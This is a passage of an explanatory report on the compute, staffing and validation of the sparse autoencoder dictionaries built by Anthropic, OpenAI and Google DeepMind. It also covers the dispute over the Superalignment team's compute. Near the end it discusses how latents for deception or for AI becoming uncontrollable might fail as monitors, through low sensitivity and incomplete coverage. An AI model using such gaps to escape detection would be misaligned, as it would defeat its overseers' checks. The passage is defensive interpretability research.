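Of the three labs, only Google DeepMind disclosed how much compute its dictionaries took. Its figures imply 6 to 7 × 10²² FLOP (arithmetic operations) for the whole of Gemma Scope. OpenAI published enough detail for a rough estimate of its largest run on GPT-4, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the compute likely used to train GPT-4. Anthropic gave no total for its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries and withheld the numbers needed to estimate one. A complete dictionary would take far more compute than any of these, and Anthropic expected it to take more than training the model itself.

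### What Google DeepMind disclosed

Lieberum and colleagues wrote in their paper that Gemma Scope used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. In their announcement, they gave the cost as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. A standard approximation for the cost of training a language model makes it possible to compare the two:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Training takes about four more operations per parameter to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

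| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Gemma Scope's share | Implied cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | Over 20% | Over 6.3 × 10²² |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion | 8 trillion | 4.4 × 10²³ | About 15% | About 6.6 × 10²² |

The two figures agree well. Google trained the 9B Gemma model to imitate the predictions of a larger model, and the 15% figure leaves out the compute used to produce those predictions. Including it in Gemma's total would make Gemma Scope's share smaller.

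The list of SAEs in the paper allows a third check. An SAE's parameters are almost all in its encoder and decoder matrices, so the same approximation gives

compute ≈ 12 × latents × vector length × tokens

Each residual stream vector in Gemma 2 9B contains 3,584 numbers. Training an SAE with 131,072 latents on 8 billion of these vectors should therefore take about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The team's timings are consistent with this estimate. One batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips running at about half their theoretical speed. At that rate, the whole run would take about a day.

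Based on the widths, sites and token counts, training one SAE of each kind would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Half of this comes from the SAEs with 131,072 latents at every site in the 9B model, and another 30% from six SAEs with about a million latents each. Google DeepMind released nearly five versions of each SAE on average, with different values of L0. If the versions are spread evenly, the released SAEs took about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP in total. That is most of the disclosed compute, so the disclosed figure probably includes few trial runs, although these numbers are too rough to estimate how many.

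### Storing the activations

The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations to disk, roughly a million times the size of English Wikipedia. At four bytes per number, 8 billion residual stream vectors from the 9B model take up about 0.1 PiB. The SAEs cover 126 sites in that model and 78 in the 2B model, and storing the activations from all these sites took about 17 PiB. The rest was for longer training runs, the 27B model and a reserve of extra tokens.

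Storing this much data saved compute. Running Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a single pass produces the activations for all 126 sites. That is a small part of the project's total compute, but about three times what it takes to train one SAE with 131,072 latents. Repeating the pass for every SAE would have used more compute than training them. By the team's calculations, keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them. Storing the activations also let the researchers retrain SAEs and try different sparsity penalties without running Gemma again.

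Lieberum and colleagues thought that generating activations as needed would suit a lab that had limited disk space or already knew exactly which settings it wanted. Slow disks would also be a reason not to store activations. An SAE does so little computation per vector that training just one on the 9B model, without waiting for data, requires reading more than a gibibyte per second.

### Estimating OpenAI's largest run

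Gao and colleagues gave the size of their largest dictionary (2²⁴, or about 16.8 million latents) and its 40 billion training tokens, but not the compute they used or the length of GPT-4's activation vectors. An estimate of the compute also depends on how they did the arithmetic, because they wrote software to skip most of it.

Training an SAE in the ordinary way takes six large matrix multiplications. OpenAI's sparse kernels, which are low-level programs for its GPUs, do the calculations only for the k active latents where possible, not for all n. If d is the length of the activation vector, the approximate costs per token are:

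| Step | Ordinary cost | Cost with OpenAI's method |
|---|---|---|
| Score every latent with the encoder | 2nd | 2nd |
| Rebuild the vector with the decoder | 2nd | 2kd |
| Work out changes to the decoder | 2nd | 2kd |
| Work out how each activation affects the loss | 2nd | 2kd |
| Work out changes to the encoder | 2nd | 2kd |
| Work out changes to the offset subtracted from the input | 2nd | Almost nothing, because it takes one calculation per batch |
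| Total | 12nd | About 2nd |

The first step still takes a lot of compute because the SAE has to score every latent to find the k highest. When k is tiny compared with n, the other five steps take almost none, so total compute falls by a factor approaching six. Gao and colleagues found that the first step accounted for much of the compute in practice.

For 16.8 million latents, 40 billion tokens and an assumed vector length of 10,000, the estimate is

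2 × 16.8 million × 10,000 × 40 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

Without the sparse kernels, the compute would be about 8 × 10²² FLOP, more than all of Gemma Scope used. The weakest part of this estimate is the assumed vector length of 10,000 for GPT-4. It is a reasonable guess because GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 numbers, and the estimate is proportional to this length.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It based this on the hardware and the length of the training run, and calls the estimate low-precision. By that estimate, OpenAI's largest SAE run used about 0.06% as much compute as GPT-4's training. The share would still be below 1% if the estimate were ten times too high.

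The run was still large compared with OpenAI's other SAE experiments. The compute axis on Gao and colleagues' scaling-law plot is marked from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The final run probably used about 60 times as much compute as the highest mark.

The estimate leaves out several costs:

- **Collecting the activations:** OpenAI had to run GPT-4 on the text, up to the layer five-sixths of the way through. This takes about two operations per token for each parameter the model uses. If GPT-4 uses about 200 billion parameters per token, a number OpenAI has not disclosed, collecting 40 billion activation vectors would have cost as much as training the SAE.
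- **The auxiliary loss:** The method for reviving dead latents added about 10%.
- **Trial runs:** The team trained many smaller SAEs to choose settings and fit its scaling laws. Those on GPT-2 small were cheap. For example, trying 20 combinations of settings for a standard SAE with 32,768 latents would have cost only about 2% as much as the final run. The total for GPT-4 is unknown.
- **Failed runs:** OpenAI did not say how many runs failed. At large scale, the auxiliary loss occasionally produced invalid numbers, which the team had to set to zero to stop the run from collapsing. Some GPT-4 SAEs also became unstable at high learning rates until the team limited the size of each update.

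The full project may therefore have used several times as much compute as the final run. Even ten times the final run's compute would be only about 0.6% of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4.

### Splitting the dictionary across GPUs

A dictionary this large does not fit on one GPU. With vectors of length 10,000, it would have about 335 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GPT-3. Training also requires storing two extra numbers for each parameter, which are used to calculate how far to adjust it, and OpenAI's team kept a running average of the parameters as well. At four bytes per number, storing all of this would take more than 5 terabytes, while a leading data-centre GPU of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory.

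OpenAI split its largest SAE into 512 shards of 32,768 latents each. Each shard can score its own latents, but finding the k highest overall requires the shards to exchange their top candidates for each batch. To limit this traffic, the team capped the number of candidates from each shard at about twice its even share.

Some common ways of splitting a language model across GPUs do not work for an SAE. A lab can put different layers of a language model on different GPUs and keep them all busy, but an SAE has only two layers. With so few layers, a GPU also has little else to do while it waits for data from the others. OpenAI reduced the overhead by using large batches, usually of 131,072 tokens, where earlier projects had typically used 2,048 or 4,096. Large batches did not noticeably worsen the final reconstruction error when the team adjusted the other settings to match. Gao and colleagues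 reported that a simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest SAE sizes.

For its smallest SAEs, Google DeepMind gave each chip a copy of the whole SAE and a different part of the batch, because moving data onto the chips took longer than the training calculations. For larger SAEs, it split the latents across chips, as OpenAI did.

### The run OpenAI could not finish

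Even with these savings, OpenAI stopped training its largest dictionary while the error was still falling. Gao and colleagues attributed this to a lack of compute and left the dictionary out of their scaling law for converged SAEs. More training could therefore have improved the dictionary that OpenAI used to show that its method worked at scale.

By a very rough calculation, OpenAI's 40 billion tokens would be between a seventh and a little over half of what its GPT-4 dictionary of 16.8 million latents needed to converge. In one of OpenAI's experiments, small dictionaries with about 65,000 latents seem to have needed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, depending on the learning rate. The GPT-4 dictionary is 256 times as large. If those figures also apply to GPT-4, where the number of tokens needed grows as n^0.65 (n is the number of latents), the larger dictionary would have needed roughly 70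 to 290 billion.

Under the same assumptions, even 290 billion tokens would have required less than half a percent of GPT-4's training compute. The project was probably limited by its share of OpenAI's compute rather than by the total, although the company had pledged a fifth of its compute to the Superalignment team that ran the project.

### What Anthropic withheld

Templeton and colleagues kept details of Claude 3 Sonnet private for safety and competitive reasons. They left out the number of training tokens, the length of Sonnet's activation vectors, and the compute figures in their scaling-law plots.

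In its April notes, Anthropic describes 200,000 training steps as a reasonable default, with 2,048 or 4,096 tokens in each, for a total of about 0.4 or 0.8 billion tokens. This default is a poor guide to the Sonnet runs because the team used scaling laws to vary the number of steps, and the results in the notes come from small models.

Assuming ordinary dense arithmetic and a vector length of 10,000, training 34 million latents takes an estimated 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per billion tokens. If Anthropic used 40 billion tokens, as OpenAI did, its largest run would have taken about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, twelve times the estimate for OpenAI. Training on 20 billion tokens would halve this estimate for Anthropic, and software like OpenAI's sparse kernels would remove most of the remaining difference. Anthropic has not published enough to determine how many tokens it used or whether it had such software.

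Anthropic confirmed in its announcement that the work needed heavy parallel computation. According to *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a post about a discussion among the company's researchers, the SAEs for small models ran on a single GPU, while those for commercial models needed several.

Templeton and colleagues regarded the compute as needed only once. With a trained dictionary, a lab can usually find latents for a particular purpose using one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas a linear probe may need a new set of labelled examples for each concept. This is a good argument for SAEs if a lab wants to study thousands of concepts, or does not know in advance which ones matter. It is weaker if the lab has a short list of behaviours to monitor, because training a few probes takes almost no compute by comparison.

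### What full coverage would cost

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, and they did not know how they would tell when they had found them all. They wrote that the compute needed to find every feature in every layer "won't be tenable".

A dictionary with a billion living latents is a useful example. Anthropic's coverage experiment suggests that it would take about this many to find a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Anthropic's largest dictionary had 12 million living latents, so the new one would need 83 times as many. If the amount of training data has to grow in the same proportion, the cost rises by the square of that number:

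(1 billion ÷ 12 million)² ≈ 6,900

This assumes that 65% of the latents in the larger dictionary would also be dead. If training could keep them all alive, the increase would be about 2,500 times.

Anthropic's expectation that full coverage would take more compute than training the model looks plausible on these numbers. Even if its largest run had used only a billion tokens, 6,900 times that run's compute would be about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without sparse kernels. Epoch AI's estimate for training Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the Claude 3 family, is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sparse kernels could bring the total below that estimate, but the total covers only one layer.

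OpenAI's scaling law gives a lower figure. With tokens growing only as n^0.65, compute grows as n^1.65. Going from 16.8 million latents to a billion would then cost

(1 billion ÷ 16.8 million)^1.65 ≈ 850

times as much. The table applies both rules to the estimate for the GPT-4 run, and goes up to a trillion latents because OpenAI thought a full map might need that many.

| Latents | Tokens, growing as n^0.65 | Compute relative to training GPT-4 | Tokens, growing in proportion to n | Compute relative to training GPT-4 |
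|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 40 billion | 0.0006 | 40 billion | 0.0006 |
| 1 billion | 570 billion | 0.5 | 2.4 trillion | 2.3 |
| 1 trillion | 51 trillion | 48,000 | 2.4 quadrillion | 2.3 million |

These figures cover one layer and exclude the compute used to run GPT-4. They are also extrapolated from an unfinished run, so training the larger dictionaries to convergence would take more compute.

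The n^0.65 rule must eventually fail because latents would have too few training examples. We can estimate how soon from Anthropic's coverage result, which suggests that a dictionary with 16.8 million latents should be able to find a concept that appears about once in 16.8 million tokens. Its 40 billion training tokens would contain about 2,400 examples of that concept. Under the rule, the rarest concept a dictionary could find would have about 570 examples with a billion latents and about 50 with a trillion. If an SAE needs some minimum number of examples to learn a concept, the data must eventually grow in proportion to the dictionary, and the higher-compute columns of the table apply.

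Gao and colleagues noted that an infinitely wide TopK SAE would already be optimal before training because of how they set its starting weights, so in theory the exponent could stay very slightly below 1. They did not think this would matter much at realistic sizes.

Both labs wanted to use less compute, and both considered borrowing from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. An SAE built this way would not have to score every latent, the one large calculation that OpenAI's kernels could not eliminate. Anthropic also hoped to learn rare features from less data by training the SAE on how activations affect the model's output as well as on the activations themselves. In a brief test on a one-layer model, the resulting latents looked about as good as ordinary ones.

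Hardware has made some of these dictionaries more practical since 2024. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. At that rate, a dictionary with a billion latents for one layer of GPT-4 would take less than a day to train under OpenAI's rule, or three to four days if the data grew in proportion. This assumes that an SAE could use the hardware as efficiently as a language model does. A trillion latents would take about 200 years even under OpenAI's rule. The newest models are much larger than GPT-4 and would probably need larger dictionaries. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in 2025, took 22 times as much compute to train as GPT-4.

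## How many people did the work, and what did they have to build?

The main papers on these dictionaries have 26 authors at Anthropic, nine at OpenAI and ten at Google DeepMind. None of the labs published how much time those people spent, so staff time is even harder to estimate than compute. Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed statements of who did what. At both companies, a few people built the core training system. Anthropic's larger group also built tools for studying millions of latents and ran many more experiments on what the latents meant.

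### Authors and team sizes

An author count gives the same weight to very different amounts of work. "Scaling Monosemanticity" lists Adly Templeton and Tom Conerly as core contributors, and they worked on nearly every part of Anthropic's training system. Edward Rees helped add support for images, and Esin Durmus, Francesco Mosconi and Daniel Freeman helped find safety-related latents.

The count also leaves out people who helped. Other teams at Anthropic trained Claude 3 Sonnet and supported the computing cluster, and four non-author colleagues helped with a dataset of unsafe code. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues thank two non-authors, William Saunders for an early tool for viewing latents and Manas Joglekar for improving the software that loaded activations.

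Anthropic said in its April 2024 notes that its interpretability team had 17 people and had hired ten during 2023, so some of the paper's 26 authors probably came from other teams. Templeton and colleagues wrote that scaling SAEs had been "a major priority" for the interpretability team in the eight months since *Towards Monosemanticity*. If all 17 people had worked on nothing else for those eight months, the total would have been about 11 person-years.

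The team's actual total was probably lower, because the team had been smaller in the autumn and some of its groups worked on attention and circuits. But the calculation leaves out authors from other teams, so it is only a rough guide. Anthropic's job advert for *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, online by April 2024, listed a salary of $280,000 to $520,000 a year. At those salaries, 11 person-years would cost about $3 million to $6 million, before equity and benefits. A similar calculation is not possible for OpenAI, because Gao and colleagues did not report when their project began or how much of their time it took.

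Mechanistic interpretability was such a small field that even a few person-years of work were a lot. Anthropic estimated in April 2024 that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, about a third of them at Anthropic. The three papers have 45 authors, although some, such as OpenAI's Alec Radford, mainly gave advice.

### What Anthropic built

In the job advert, Anthropic asked for people who could collect activations at large scale, split training across many GPUs and plan for hardware failures.

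Making a dictionary for Sonnet took a long chain of computing jobs. The team had to run Sonnet on text, save the activations, shuffle them, train the SAE, and then search for passages that activated each latent. Most of these jobs depended on the output of an earlier one, so the team built an orchestration framework, a program that manages the chain automatically. Conerly, Templeton and Tom Henighan designed it, and Jonathan Marcus built the core of the version used for Sonnet. Marcus and Brian Chen added a web page for tracking each job's progress, and Templeton made it possible to run only part of the chain.

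Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to have related activations. Without shuffling, each training batch would contain many similar vectors, and the SAE could learn patterns that come only from the order of the data. Shuffling is easy when the vectors fit in one computer's memory, but Sonnet's vectors did not fit.

Public figures for the amount of data are second-hand or imprecise. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com of Anthropic's June 2024 engineering post, the team had to shuffle 100 terabytes of activations. Its first method was too slow, so it switched to one that shuffles the data in several passes across many machines. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a viewer's notes on a discussion among the researchers, gives the amount as petabytes (thousands of terabytes). Anthropic's job adverts also mentioned "petabytes"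 by September 2024. These figures may refer to different datasets or times.

The storage figures give a rough idea of how many tokens Anthropic might have used, which it has not disclosed. When Goodfire collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. At that rate, 100 terabytes would hold about 9 billion tokens and a petabyte about 90 billion. Sonnet's vectors may be longer or shorter than Kimi's, and Anthropic may have stored them differently.

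Shuffling in several passes can help because it creates fewer small fragments of data, which are slow to read and write in large numbers. Suppose 1,000 machines each hold part of the data. If each machine deals its vectors at random into 1,000 piles, and each pile is then shuffled in memory, the machines create a million fragments, because every machine contributes to every pile. If they instead deal into 32 large piles and then split each of those into 32 smaller ones, they end up with 1,024 piles but create only about 64,000 fragments. However, they have to read and write all the data an extra time.

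Templeton wrote the software that split a single SAE across several chips, as OpenAI also had to do. Templeton and Conerly then sped up data loading so that the chips would not sit idle.

To learn what a latent means, researchers need to see text that activates it. For each latent, the team collected the passages with the strongest activations, along with random samples from several ranges of weaker activation. Storing 20 passages for each of the 12 million living latents in the largest dictionary would require 240 million passages. The team took the text from two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, and chose images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Templeton, Marcus and Conerly expanded the system to handle millions of latents, and Chen and Adam Pearce built the pages that displayed them.

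For the steering experiments, Andy Jones extended the team's existing tools to record Sonnet's activations and put altered ones back into the model while it ran. Emmanuel Ameisen added a way to estimate each latent's effect on the output, and later worked with Craig Citro to make such experiments possible with millions of latents. Jack Lindsey built an interface for steering, and Conerly made it faster.

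Conerly pushed for the team to train a standard set of SAEs regularly. This gave researchers a baseline for testing new ideas and helped them notice when a code change had made the results worse. Templeton organized a clean-up of the code that involved nine other authors.

The improvements to the training method came from many experiments. Trenton Bricken proposed the new sparsity penalty and tried it on a related problem before Conerly and Templeton confirmed that it helped here. Hoagy Cunningham, who had led one of the 2023 studies from outside the large labs, tested whether SAEs would work on Sonnet's residual stream. A penalty based on the tanh function improved scores on the team's metrics but made the latents harder to interpret, for reasons the researchers did not understand. The paper covers the tanh experiment in one sentence, with no indication of how much work it took.

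According to the viewer's notes, the researchers often had to choose between writing code quickly for one experiment and writing it carefully for long-term use. They first wrote quick code for shuffling, but as the datasets grew, shuffling slowed experiments so much that the team decided to redesign it.

### How OpenAI divided the work

OpenAI's group was smaller, and one person did much more of the technical work. Gao and colleagues list Leo Gao as the primary contributor and three others as core research contributors:

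- **Leo Gao** wrote the training code and the basic infrastructure for the GPT-4 experiments, including the sparse kernels and the software for splitting the SAE across GPUs. Gao also ran most of the scaling experiments and designed the test that compared latents with 61 known concepts.
- **Tom Dupré la Tour** studied shrinkage, trained the Gated SAEs that the team compared with TopK, and helped refine the scaling laws.
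- **Henk Tillman** worked on the n-gram explanations and on software for collecting activations, and looked for interesting latents, including safety-related ones.
- **Jeff Wu** measured the effects of removing latents, wrote the code for the public website and managed the core researchers.

The other five authors had narrower roles. Gabriel Goh suggested using TopK. Radford suggested the constant term in the scaling laws, which led to the puzzle of the error floor. Rajan Troll advised on training and systems. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the wider team.

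Anthropic's paper has 26 authors and OpenAI's has nine, but these counts are a poor measure of efficiency because the Anthropic team did more kinds of work. Its researchers also ran steering experiments on Sonnet, surveyed whole families of concepts and built interactive figures, while OpenAI did much less of this on GPT-4. The two groups look more alike when only the core training system is counted. Templeton, Conerly and Marcus did most of that work at Anthropic, and Gao did most of it at OpenAI. Training a very large SAE may therefore need only a few skilled engineers if the company already has a computing cluster and people to run it.

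### The Superalignment team and its compute

Gao and colleagues belonged to the interpretability group of OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort and aimed to solve the problem within four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

The team lost both its leaders in May 2024, about three weeks before the SAE paper came out. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced his departure first, and Leike followed within hours, according to Hetzner (2024). On 17 May, Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same day, Goldman and Kahn (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team. In the SAE paper, the researchers thank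 Leike and Sutskever for leading the team, and David Farhi for supporting their work afterwards.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, gives the most detailed account of the compute dispute. About half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller share of the regular quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

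OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had replied publicly to Leike's posts, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". Kahn quotes neither of them on the 20% pledge. OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them within the company. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI presented this as bringing them into its broader research arm.

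The pledge was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. On the last reading, a small share in the first year would not have broken the promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year, before the team could receive any compute planned for later.

The team received only 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, as summarized in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. This figure may not be directly comparable with the 20% pledge, which covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

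These reports are consistent with Gao and colleagues' explanation that they stopped their largest run early for lack of compute. But none of them mentions that run, and even a team with a small share of OpenAI's resources might have been able to finish it. OpenAI may have refused a request for more compute, or the team may have preferred to use its compute for other projects.

### What else these people might have done

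The biggest sacrifice in the 2024 work may have been the other research these people could have done. The contribution statements don't identify that research, and neither company published a list of projects it postponed.

Work on the large dictionaries may have delayed other research at Anthropic. In the company's April notes, four researchers credited on the Sonnet paper described a brief test of SAEs trained partly on how activations affect a model's output. They wrote that they might not return to the idea for a few months and invited others to try it. They did not give a reason, but two of them, Templeton and Bricken, were also working on the large dictionaries.

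For the OpenAI researchers, the most likely alternative was probably other interpretability research. Six of the nine authors had co-written OpenAI's 2023 study on using language models to explain neurons, and all four main contributors had worked on Transformer Debugger, a tool for investigating small language models. But some of them could have joined the Superalignment team's other safety projects, such as using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Wu had left OpenAI by late August 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

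Anthropic's engineers could have worked on an even wider range of projects, because experience with GPUs and large distributed systems is useful for almost any AI project, including training the next Claude model. Some of the software they built, such as tools for managing jobs on a cluster or changing a model's activations while it runs, can also support other interpretability methods. Counting all of that work toward the SAEs would therefore overstate the effort they required.

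## What had been validated when the labs scaled up, and what had not?

By the middle of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs on production models and found many latents that people could interpret. They had much less evidence that a dictionary describes its model accurately, or that it does any practical job better than a simpler tool. Both labs acknowledged these gaps in their papers. The doubts concern five questions, and a good result on one does not settle the others. For instance, an SAE could rebuild a model's activations perfectly from latents that match nothing the model uses.

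| Question | What a "yes" would require |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The model computes the same things when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its activations. |
| Completeness and sensitivity | Every concept the model represents has a latent, which fires whenever the concept is present. |
| Objective | SAEs with a lower training loss have better latents. |
| Reality | Each latent matches a unit that the model itself uses, and is not a product of the training method. |
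| Usefulness | Latents do better on a practical task than the best simpler method with similar resources. |

### Does the dictionary preserve what the model computes?

For Claude 3 Sonnet, the main evidence is that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Variance explained is

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x is an activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction and x̄ is the average vector. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's dictionaries therefore missed up to 35% of the variance. The measure also gives no extra weight to variation that affects the output. If activations vary only slightly along the direction that decides whether a model refuses a request, an SAE can ignore that direction at almost no cost to its score.

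A more direct test is to run the model on the reconstructions and see how much worse it predicts text. Researchers usually report the share of the loss recovered:

(Z − S) / (Z − M)

An SAE can be tested by running the model on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its own activations and measuring how much its prediction loss rises. The result is given as a percentage, where 100% means the loss is unchanged and 0% means it is as high as when the activations are all set to zero. OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4. But Gao and colleagues also reported that GPT-4, running on the same reconstructions, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Both results describe the same rise in loss, but the first compares it with the effect of zeroing the activations and the second with the effect of training on less compute.

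Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has worked out by that layer, including which words it has read. Z is therefore very large, and almost any reconstruction scores well against it. OpenAI did not publish the losses themselves, but suppose GPT-4's normal loss is 1.8 and its loss with zeroed activations is 11.8, about what it would get by guessing at random among 130,000 tokens. A score of 98.2% then means that using the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss by 1.8% of the 10-point gap. The loss goes from 1.8 to 1.98, a 10% increase. Language models improve so slowly with compute that reversing an increase of this size can take roughly ten times as much compute.

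Scores for loss recovered are also hard to compare across experiments. The 79% that Anthropic reported for its one-layer model in 2023 used a much milder baseline, deleting an MLP layer, which leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. The rise from 79% to 98.2% therefore does not measure progress. Gao and colleagues considered the comparison with training compute more natural, and gave the 98.2% only in a footnote.

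The compute comparison is more informative, but it still relies on average loss over ordinary text, so it does not show which abilities GPT-4 lost. A smaller model trained normally and a large model running on SAE reconstructions could have the same average loss and fail on quite different tasks. Prediction loss also depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so it would not change if the SAE shifted probability among the other tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured KL divergence, which compares the full set of probabilities with and without the SAE.

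Wes Gurnee, whose work Templeton and colleagues cite, had found a more specific problem in March 2024. Gurnee used public SAEs for GPT-2 small and compared two ways of disturbing its residual stream:

1. Replace an activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, which is some distance away from the original.
2. Replace it with a random vector at exactly the same distance from the original.

The two substitutes have the same reconstruction error, so they would score equally well in SAE training. But over 2 million tokens, the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Errors building up over a passage did not explain it either, because the gap remained when Gurnee replaced the vector for a single token. Many individual reconstructions did no more damage than a random error,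 while others did far more. For SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee did not know the cause. Random errors may do less harm because they fall mostly in directions that the model ignores, while an SAE's errors fall in directions where real activations vary. Even so, the result shows that reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour an SAE preserves. OpenAI's experiments on GPT-2 small support this, because TopK SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than other designs did at the same sparsity and reconstruction error.

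Anthropic did not publish a figure for how well Sonnet predicts text from reconstructions alone. Its steering experiments do not measure this either, because the team added the reconstruction error back before running the later layers, so those layers still received whatever the dictionary had missed. The experiments show that changing a latent affects the full model, but not that the latents are enough to run it.

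Even a perfect reconstruction would describe only the model's state at one layer. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that much more work was needed to find out how the model computes its features and later uses them.

### Does a latent fire whenever its concept is present?

Specificity and sensitivity are two different conditional probabilities:

specificity = P(concept is present, given that the latent fires)

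sensitivity = P(latent fires, given that the concept is present)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are about planning a cyberattack, and a latent fires on 50 conversations, 49 of which are among those 100. Its specificity is 98%, so it looks almost perfect to anyone who reads the conversations that activate it. But its sensitivity is only 49%, and a monitor that relied on it would miss 51 of the 100.

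Anthropic said that it could not yet measure sensitivity rigorously at scale. Doing so requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, which is hard to generate, and an accurate description of the latent. A latent described as "bridges" may represent only suspension bridges seen from a distance, so it would be correct for it not to activate on most text about bridges. Templeton and colleagues expected sensitivity to be harder to measure for more abstract concepts, which is a particular problem for deception and other concepts that matter for safety.

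OpenAI ran into the same gap. Anthropic used "sensitivity" to mean how often a latent fires on text that fits its explanation. Gao and colleagues called this the explanation's precision, and found it too resource-intensive to check for ordinary English.

Sonnet's California latent fires most strongly on text that comes after the word "California", not on the word itself. A simple test that looked only at the word would therefore underestimate the latent's sensitivity.

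Weak activations are another difficulty. Templeton and colleagues were not too concerned that weak activations were often less specific, because strong ones have the most effect on the model. They also found that rounding weak activations down to zero could make a latent more specific without adding much reconstruction error. But for a monitor, rounding is only safe if weak activations rarely mark real cases. One reader, commenting on *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), a critique of the Sonnet paper, looked through the examples for a latent about AI becoming uncontrollable. Some of the weakest activations were on text plainly about that subject, including a line about machines programmed to destroy all technology other than their own. The reader chose the example by hand, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that any threshold above zero would miss some real cases.

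Anthropic had measured completeness directly and found that even its largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs. With low coverage and unknown sensitivity, researchers could conclude little when no relevant latent fired. If no latent for deception fires, the model may be honest, but the latent may also be unreliable, or the dictionary may lack a latent for that kind of deception. In mid-2024, safety researchers could not exclude either of the last two explanations, so they could not use the absence of such latents to rule out dangerous behaviour.

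### Does a lower loss mean better latents?

The labs' scaling laws are only as useful as the measure of error they predict. Templeton and colleagues called the training loss "only a proxy" for interpretable latents that explain the model's behaviour, and said they had little confidence that it was the best proxy.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" lists "Inability to Evaluate" among its fundamental limitations. Nobody knew the right balance between reconstruction error and sparsity, or how to recognize it. The team could therefore study precisely how to lower the loss without knowing whether this brought it closer to its goal of interpretability.

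Anthropic had already found that a tanh penalty improved its metrics but made the latents harder to interpret, which showed that a team could choose a worse dictionary by following its metrics. Tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty is 0.76 for an activation of 1 and almost exactly 1 for an activation of 5, which is closer to counting the active latents. Penalizing the count does not always make latents harder to interpret, since Google DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs do so directly and were about as interpretable as other designs.

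OpenAI had similar reservations. Gao and colleagues wrote that the real goal was to find features useful for applications. On GPT-2 small, their other measures generally improved as dictionary size increased, which was the best evidence available that larger SAEs with lower error also had better latents. They left it to future work to find out which measures best predict usefulness in practice.

### Are the latents the model's own units?

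A latent can have a clear meaning without being something the model treats as a unit. Till (2024) argues in a February blog post, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, that the L1 penalty rewards an SAE for learning common combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

For example, suppose two features often occur together, each with strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. If each has its own latent, the penalty on a token that contains both is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Using the single latent therefore lowers the penalty by about 0.59λ each time the two features occur together.

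Now suppose that the SAE has three latents, and that the model also has a rarer third feature of strength 1. The third latent can represent either the combination or the rare feature. Leaving out the rare feature adds 1 to the squared error whenever it occurs, but saves a penalty of λ. Ignoring shrinkage, the combination is the better choice if

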